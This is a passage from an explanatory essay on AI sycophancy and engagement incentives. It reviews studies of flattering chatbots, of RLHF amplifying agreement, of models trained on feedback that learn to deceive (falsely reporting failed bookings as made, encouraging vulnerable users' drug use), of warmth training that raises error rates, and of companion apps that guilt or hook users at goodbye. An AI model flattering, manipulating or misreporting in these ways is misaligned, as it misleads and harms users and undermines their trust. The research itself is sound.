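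The Reddit figure alone does not prove flattery. The team picked only posts that readers had condemned, so a model that had different moral standards or made mistakes would also clear some posters. A better test is to give a model each side of the same quarrel. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark from several of the same researchers, models affirmed both sides in 48 percent of moral conflicts, according to *When the market asks no price*, a paper that applies market concepts to chatbot conversations. Different moral standards cannot easily explain that result, although in some quarrels neither side is at fault.

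The two experiments tested how people react to such affirmation. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel from the Reddit forum, imagined themselves as the poster, and read an AI reply that either excused or blamed them. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

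Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales (zero to seven for trust). Cheng and colleagues estimated the following differences between the flattering and critical replies.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
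| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants thus gave higher ratings to a chatbot that left them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologize. Many of them may not have wanted flattery. They mentioned the chatbot's objectivity about as often when it flattered them as when it criticized them, and some called the flattering one "fair". They seem to have assumed that a favorable verdict was accurate. A company that looked only at the ratings would see no sign of a problem.

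The weak point of the design is the critical chatbot, which was instructed to condemn the user whatever had happened. Few people would enjoy eight rounds of condemnation, so the results show that people prefer flattery to constant disapproval, but not that they prefer it to a fair assessment. The earlier version also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the gap in willingness to apologize may come from criticism making people more contrite.

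### Extra encouragement in economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that flattered more in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a pool of 30. For example, participants had to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or choose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Some decisions had a correct answer, and others depended on taste or morals.

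For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, talked to a baseline chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic one, depending on random assignment. The baseline chatbot was prompted to resemble ChatGPT's style. The more sycophantic one had the same prompt plus an instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o in about half of its conversations and on the newer GPT-5.2 in the rest.

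To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, another model read all roughly 10,000 conversations and recorded which arguments the chatbot raised. In the average baseline conversation, 62 percent of the arguments supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction raised that share to 77 percent.

Even the baseline chatbot was therefore sycophantic, yet it made people's decisions less extreme. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was about 0.22 standard deviations smaller than when they decided without a chatbot. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged.

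After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales and chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. They did not know how the chatbots differed, and for a random 1 percent of participants, one of their choices took effect. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, compared with an average of 65 percent, though that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

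These effects are tiny. By comparison, using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share of people who chose the same chatbot again by more than 5 points. The sample was large enough to make a sizable benefit from extra flattery unlikely, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −3.1 to +0.1 points for its effect on that share. Extra flattery did not lengthen conversations either. Participants sent an average of 4.4 messages to the more sycophantic chatbot and 4.6 to the baseline one, although a four-minute limit and a bonus for engaged conversation left little room for a difference.

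The more sycophantic chatbot probably seemed less useful because it gave encouragement in place of information. Both chatbots were prompted to reply in about two sentences, so a sentence of reassurance left less room for arithmetic or for a risk the participant had overlooked. On decisions with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the statistical model. The difference between the chatbots is too uncertain to confirm or rule out this explanation. On decisions without a correct answer, participants felt more certain of their choices after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, even though they rated it slightly lower overall.

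### Why both results can hold

The contradiction mostly disappears once one looks at what each flattering chatbot was up against.

| | Quarrels | Economic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | Treated the user's actions as justified, about as often as commercial models | Had extra instructions to make the user feel confident |
| Comparison chatbot | Treated the user's actions as unjustified | Resembled ChatGPT |
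| Group without a chatbot | No | Yes |
| Chatbots each participant met | One | Both |
| Measure of return | Stated likelihood, from 1 to 7 | Choice of the same or a different chatbot, binding for 1 percent |
| Effect of flattery on return | +0.61 points (own quarrel) | −1.5 percentage points |

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the usual flattery of commercial chatbots to harsh criticism, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people also preferred it to stronger flattery. Both results fit the idea that people like some validation but can get too much of it. Economists call the amount of a good beyond which more makes people less satisfied a bliss point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to it.

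To illustrate with an invented curve, suppose people are happiest when 65 percent of a chatbot's arguments support them, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from 65. The baseline chatbot, at 62 percent, gets a dissatisfaction score of 3², or 9. The more sycophantic one, at 77 percent, gets 144, and a harsh critic at 20 percent gets 2,025. People would then choose the baseline chatbot over the more sycophantic one, and either over the critic.

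The 65 percent figure is a guess, however. If satisfaction falls equally fast on both sides of its peak, a preference for 62 over 77 percent means only that the peak is below their midpoint of about 70 percent. It could be at 65 percent or at 50, where the chatbot raises as many arguments against the user as for them. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, and the critical chatbot in the live quarrel experiment had instructions to condemn the user. Some participants in the imagined quarrels read criticism written in the tone of a close friend, but neither team tested live conversations with a chatbot instructed to be both frank and kind, which a company worried about its reputation would most want to try.

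If users prefer a certain amount of flattery, their signals will push each new model toward that amount and no further. The within-firm part of the Price equation would be positive for models below that amount and negative for models above it. This would limit the conflict between conversation-level success and the company's reputation but not remove it. People in the quarrel experiments liked a chatbot that flattered at commercial levels, and it left them less willing to make amends than the critical chatbot did. The preferred amount presumably differs between people, and a chatbot that remembers its users could learn to give each of them as much flattery as they like, even if that is a great deal.

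The subject of the conversation matters too. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot is judging the user's own conduct, the other party is absent, and nothing in the conversation exposes a mistake. Encouragement helps little with a tax estimate, especially when a correct answer can earn a $3 bonus. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's economic study were more eager to consult a chatbot about complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less eager to do so about moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann pooled the ratings from all 30 decisions, so the slight dislike of extra flattery may not hold for the moral ones. They warn that flattery could have stronger effects on choices that touch people's identity or ego.

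Another difference is that participants in the economic study talked to both kinds of chatbot within an hour or so and could compare them, while those in the quarrel study talked to only one. Users in an A/B test also see only one version. If comparison helps people notice flattery, which neither study tested, an A/B test will tend to make flattery look more popular than a side-by-side trial would.

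### Agreement without praise

People may respond differently to agreement and to praise. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, *Be friendly, not friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) found in an experiment on attitudes toward self-driving vehicles that agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI. The participants' attitudes toward the vehicles hardly changed.

Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern in the imagined quarrels, where they made half of the replies sound like a machine and half like a close friend. When the reply sounded like a friend, taking the user's side raised the intention to return by 0.57 points less and trust in the model's morals by 0.63 points less. The estimate for returning is only just statistically significant. Perhaps warmth on top of agreement makes people suspect that the chatbot is trying to please them, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

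If the pattern is real, user signals will favor matter-of-fact agreement over gushing praise. A company that relies on public ridicule to find its mistakes will then have more trouble finding them, because people are less likely to share screenshots of matter-of-fact agreement. Such agreement may also influence people's decisions more than praise does. When Conlon and Schwardmann separated the elements of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted participants' final positions, and flattering language was the weakest predictor.

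Researchers know little about how much sycophancy users notice. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy and found none that explicitly measured how people perceive it. People also disagree about what counts. When research assistants rated the same conversations for flattery on a nine-point scale, the correlation between two assistants' ratings was only 0.22. Thumbs ratings from millions of users can still combine to push chatbots strongly toward flattery, even if most of those users would not call the responses flattering.

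### Sycophancy in 54 commercial models

If users rewarded ever more flattery and nothing held it back, successive models should become steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 decisions, to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 percent were less one-sided than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic chatbot.

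The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has increased only slightly, and the increase is not statistically significant. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot. That chatbot did not make decisions more extreme than having no chatbot did.

The method may make the models look more alike than they are in use. In 24 percent of cases, the judging model found no arguments on either side, and the researchers assigned a score of 50 percent. They also gave every model the same short prompt, whereas companies add their own instructions to their consumer products and often let them use earlier conversations. The test covered only the first reply, so it would miss a model that starts balanced but gives way when the user pushes back.

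Conlon and Schwardmann ordered the models by release date and did not report company averages, so their comparison does not show how much customers who dislike flattery could gain by switching companies.

The two researchers consider their results consistent with companies having already matched their models to the level of sycophancy users prefer. But the average can also stay level for years if user signals push sycophancy up while evaluations and corrective training push it back down. If companies had no concern for reputation and relaxed these checks, sycophancy would stay level under the first explanation and rise under the second. A comparison of released models cannot show which explanation is right, and it would probably also miss a version like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which users had for only a few days.

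### Months of use and switching between products

The conversations in the economic study lasted about three minutes, and those in the live quarrel study took place within a 20-minute survey. Neither study tracked people over months of ordinary use. People's stated intentions to return are an uncertain guide to whether they will, and their choice of partner for one more experimental chat is only a somewhat better one.

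Effects too small for such studies to detect could matter a great deal to a company. Suppose 95 percent of a chatbot's users return each week and those who leave never come back. After a year, 6.9 percent of the original users remain. If a more flattering version raises the weekly figure to 95.5 percent, 9.1 percent remain, nearly a third more. In the economic study, the standard error on the choice to use the same chatbot again was 0.8 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an effect of half a point, but a company running an A/B test on millions of users could detect one.

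The effect could also weaken over time if people tire of constant praise, or strengthen if they become attached to a chatbot that always supports them, as some users of companion apps do. The evidence from longer use is weaker because nobody assigned the flattery at random. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was correlated with continued conversation. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people absorbed in a delusion may also talk longer and prompt more endorsement.

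People might also return to a flattering chatbot because they have come to depend on it, whether or not they would rate it highly. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who perceived an AI tutor as more sycophantic tended to have weaker control over their own learning, which was in turn associated with greater dependence on AI. Students who perceived more intellectual pushback showed the reverse pattern. These are associations, and students who already rely heavily on AI may perceive it differently. But if sycophancy does increase dependence, a company that measures success by retention will count that dependence as success.

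Participants in the economic study gave up nothing when they chose a different chatbot, but a person who leaves a real product may lose stored conversations, a familiar interface and a subscription already paid for. An employee may have to use whatever the employer has bought. Anyone who leaves to escape flattery also has to find a franker chatbot, and all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user's side.

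## Experiments that train models to win or please an audience

In both experiments on flattery, the chatbots did not change in response to people's reactions. Companies, however, feed users' reactions back into training, and several research teams have done something similar on a small scale to see how the models change. In these experiments, a model succeeds if its audience likes what it writes. The experiments don't include canceled contracts, lawsuits or bad press, so conversation-level engagement is the only pressure on the model.

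### How a choice between two replies becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its reward signal from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which then scores new replies. In the usual method, the difference between two scores reflects how often raters choose one reply over the other. If they choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A scores higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

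Training on raters' choices can turn their mild preference into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs 30 percent of the time before training, and that raters choose agreement over correction 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In an idealized version of the training, the chatbot's odds of agreeing are multiplied by 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. With the same rater preference, the chatbot ends up agreeing 39 percent of the time if β is 1 and 76 percent of the time if β is 5.

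Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule:

Change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E(e^(βr))

Here r is a reply's score, and A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance and the average are taken over the replies the chatbot gave before this training. Dividing e^(βr) by its average gives each reply a weight, and these weights average to 1, as relative fitness does. The rule therefore has the same form as the selection term of the Price equation, with replies in place of companies. The change also depends on how much the replies varied before training. If the chatbot in the example had agreed only 1 percent of the time then, a β of 5 would have raised that to 7 percent.

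Raters can favor agreement in most cases without teaching the model to agree, because the reward model's scores depend on how strong each preference is. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 2 percent of the time in a tenth. The reward model will then score corrections higher on average, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine slight preferences.

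In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that human raters favor replies that agree with the user. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The team then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's rating data for 23 features, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

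Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because the team had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

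As training with this reward model went on, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an older model, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training, so human ratings cannot be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues offer a reason for the mixed effects. They took many prompts containing a false belief, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The overall effect of training therefore depends on what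 people ask about.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it would apply to thumbs ratings like those OpenAI added in April 2025. They also calculated the minimum amount to deduct from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief to keep sycophancy from rising. In the example above, the deduction would be 0.41. To apply it, a company would need a program that reliably recognizes agreement, including agreement conveyed only by omission.

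### Weak preferences and other sources of agreement

Researchers at Meta have since found that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than the simple account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much replies in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user, and recorded whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LM Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries.

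The gap in favor of more agreeable replies was often largest when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it rose to 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A company that trains on votes from an open website may therefore get a more sycophantic chatbot than one that recruits raters to represent a range of values. The Meta team did not train any models on these ratings, so the size of that difference is unknown.

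The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from an AI judge instead of human raters. The judge used written criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Another model had written the criteria without mentioning sycophancy, yet those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one version to show the value and another to show its opposite. After 10 training steps, the versions trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the versions trained to show the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 percentage points (39.9 against 36.9 percent).

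The team chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the pull toward agreement, because a company can reintroduce it by asking for kindness in the judge's criteria.

Approval-seeking may also explain less of models' sycophancy than most accounts assume. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions with a suggested wrong answer. The models adopted that answer more often when it came from a seemingly credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. A user's suggestion also had about the same effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. Agreement on factual questions thus seems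 to come partly from a general readiness to accept new information. Training on human ratings may still contribute, since a habit that ratings have rewarded can persist even when the user won't see the reply.

The same study found that a model that resists users' suggestions can also resist suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. A company that trains against sycophancy could end up with a chatbot that is just stubborn, which business customers would also dislike.

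### Training models to sell, campaign and attract attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The title is their term for competitive success that sacrifices alignment, which means a model behaving as its makers intend. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each of these three tasks used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

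The audience was 20 invented people played by GPT-4o-mini. Each person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to produce messages like the one most of the audience chose, and discarded the other. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about the messages.

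El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version in new head-to-head contests. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check the messages against the source texts for misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. The gains below are measured in percentage points above an even split.

| Task and model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | Gain, text feedback | Misleading messages before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
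|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3 | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 | +2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Some of the deceptions were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78. In the election task, populist rhetoric also rose from 26.7 to 30.0 percent of Qwen's statements after rejection fine-tuning. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly more common in the social media task.

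The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. The trade-off therefore looks clearer in the summary than in the table. The percentages for deception are also relative to low baselines. Qwen's 57 percent rise in misrepresentation, the largest in the sales task, amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024.

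The models did not always win by deceiving. In the sales task, Qwen became more misleading and gained almost nothing, while Llama gained about 6 points with little change in its honesty. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more accurate. The gains in approval persisted when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. These results suggest that training for approval does not protect honesty, and that whether a model becomes less honest depends on the model, the task and the audience.

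Human readers confirmed one of the gains. They chose pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. This check covered one model and one task, and it tested only whether people liked the pitches.

### Models that treat only some users badly

The audience in those contests rewarded a message for its general appeal, but a chatbot that learns from its own users can adapt to each of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones before starting the next.

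At first, all of the simulated users were "gameable", the researchers' term for users who could give harmful behavior a good rating. Within a few rounds, the model in a therapy-like setting was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal to do so. In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the model could see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

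The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. Many of these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. A commercial chatbot can find similar clues in a user's earlier conversations.

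This kind of targeting is hard for a company to detect. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. It would look like an improvement in an A/B test, since both kinds of users rate it well. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Yet 2 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million people. The company might first hear of the problem from a reporter or a lawyer, when it is already harming the company as a whole.

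Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behavior. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety training into the process. This did little to reduce the behavior, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In the second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced one deception with another. The model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This result gives some experimental support to Steven Adler's worry that training against flattery would leave only the less obvious kind.

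The simulated users were other language models, and the researchers concede that the simulated ratings were unrealistic in some settings. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people rate chatbots this way. They also got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

Later work found that commercial models also treat users differently, even when the researchers have not given them such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages from invented users. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of messages from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude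 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. A person who resists correction may be secure, so the models were not necessarily singling out vulnerable people. But a company that tests for sycophancy only with messages from anonymous, open-minded users will underestimate it.

### Warmth and wrong answers

Companies can also train a chatbot directly to have a manner they expect users to like. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots and produced warmer versions of the replies with the same content. They trained five models on these replies, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, then asked the original and retrained models questions with known answers. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm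 can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The original models answered 4 to 35 percent of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The gap widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models' answer is no, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

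Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Telling those two models to be warm, without retraining them, also increased errors, but by less and less consistently. The warmth training did not reward errors, so they were a side effect of making the models warmer.

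A company could easily release such a model without noticing the extra errors, because the warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, with one exception, did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. If a health insurer used a warm model to answer 10,000 medical questions a month, an increase of 8.6 percentage points in the error rate would mean 860 more wrong answers a month, and the insurer would have to deal with the complaints. The study did not measure whether people preferred the warm replies, so it shows how warmth can harm a company but not how strongly users would select for it.

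### How large a penalty would have to be

These experiments measure the pressure from conversation-level engagement, but they cannot show how it balances against firm-level reputation, because no misleading reply had consequences for the model's maker. El and Zou's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss that would cancel the gain from training. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 7.5 more contests per 100 than an even split, and 3.1 more posts per 100 contained disinformation. The company would be worse off if each extra false post lost it more than 2.4 wins. In the sales task, Llama won 5.9 more contests per 100, with only 0.3 more misleading pitches per 100. Each extra misleading pitch would have to lose the company more than 18 sales to outweigh the gain, so refunds would not be enough, but a fine or the loss of a large retailer could be.

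Real audiences might impose part of this penalty themselves. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, but El and Zou note that real people can check a claim elsewhere and punish a false one. More capable models might find honest ways to please an audience or deceive it more skillfully, and results from models with 8 billion parameters give little indication of which is more likely.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini for the election task through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. OpenAI's rule worked because it applied before training began, whereas a fine imposed two years later doesn't change the model's training scores.

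## Companion apps and the cost of keeping users talking

Companion apps sell attachment to a chatbot that acts as a friend, a partner or a character. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, all of which tend to grow with the time people spend talking. A user who finds it hard to leave is therefore a success at both the conversation level and the firm level, at least until parents, courts or regulators object. If the resulting harm to the company restrains behavior even here, it can probably do so in products that depend less on attachment.

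### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A user's interests conflict openly with the company's when the user says goodbye, because the user wants to stop and the company gains if the conversation continues. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps respond to goodbyes, whether those responses keep people talking, and how they might harm the company.

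In records from three chatbot services, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations. The share rose with the number of messages and passed 50 percent in some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

The team then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read 200 of each app's replies to these goodbyes and marked the emotionally manipulative ones. They marked 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI, 13.5 percent for Chai and none for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to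 profit). The study's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2 percent.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies by tactic, and some replies used more than one.

- In 34 percent, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon.
- In 21 percent, it implied that being left would hurt it, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?"
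- In 20 percent, it pressed the user with questions.
- In 16 percent, it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The researchers call this a fear-of-missing-out hook.
- In 13 percent, it acted as though it could physically stop the user, for example by grabbing an arm.
- In 3 percent, it ignored the goodbye.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and got either a polite farewell or a reply using one of the first five tactics. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

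All five tactics kept people talking longer. After the polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After the hook, in which Jessie said she wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper describes this as a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, a large multiple because hardly anyone kept talking after a polite farewell. Still, an extra 82 seconds per goodbye would be valuable to an app that sells advertising.

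The hook kept people talking by making them curious, and the other tactics did so partly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these replies, as well as those from users who told Jessie she was creepy.

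The hook did not depend on attachment either. In an experiment with 1,160 people, it worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Participants who got the hook were more curious than those who got a polite farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than that group did.

### Which replies would cost the company most

De Freitas and colleagues measured the risk to the company in a separate experiment. They showed 1,137 American adults a single exchange from an invented app, in which a user said goodbye and the companion gave either a neutral reply or one of the same five manipulative replies. Participants then rated, on 100-point scales, whether they would stop using the app, whether they would criticize it to others, and whether the company was liable and deserved to be sued.

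The table combines this experiment with the one on Jessie. Each figure is the difference from the polite or neutral reply, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Tactic | Extra messages | Intention to leave | Negative word of mouth | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear-of-missing-out hook | +3.37* | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.7 | +0.6 |
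| Leaving too soon | +0.75* | +2.3 | +3.7 | +7.7* | −0.4 |
| Pressure to respond | +1.23* | +14.6* | +16.5* | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| Claim of being hurt | +0.70* | +24.4* | +26.6* | +17.6* | +14.4* |
| Physical restraint | +1.36* | +28.2* | +31.8* | +18.0* | +20.8* |

Pretending to restrain the user and pleading not to be abandoned would harm the company most. The hook got more than twice as many extra messages as restraint and did the company no measurable harm. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they apparently did not mind enough to leave or complain. A large undetected increase in intention to leave is unlikely, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the hook's effect runs from about −9 to +3.5 points.

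The risk to the company from suggesting that the user is leaving too soon is less clear. In their discussion, the researchers say that neither this tactic nor the hook had a significant effect on any of the risks, but their results show a rise in perceived liability for this tactic. The experiment included 20 comparisons, so one result of that strength could easily be chance. The liability ratings are also hard to interpret, because participants rated the company's liability at 58 out of 100 even when the reply was neutral.

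Intentions stated after reading one exchange are weak evidence of what customers will do. People may also react differently when the same tactic appears every evening. According to an abstract for a talk by De Freitas, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate. A tactic may therefore become less effective as users learn to recognize it, or developers may need to keep inventing new ones.

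The researchers saw a small example of reputational damage after the experiment with Jessie, when a participant posted a screenshot of her farewell on Reddit and other participants joined in, calling the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". Similar public mockery helped to end the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Replies that look strange in a screenshot are the most likely to be mocked, and a promise of one more thing doesn't look strange.

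A company that used these results to tune its app would drop the pleading and grabbing but keep the hook. It would lose little engagement and avoid most of the measured risk, but users would find it no easier to leave. ChatGPT's teasers, which OpenAI reduced in March 2026, were similar hooks.

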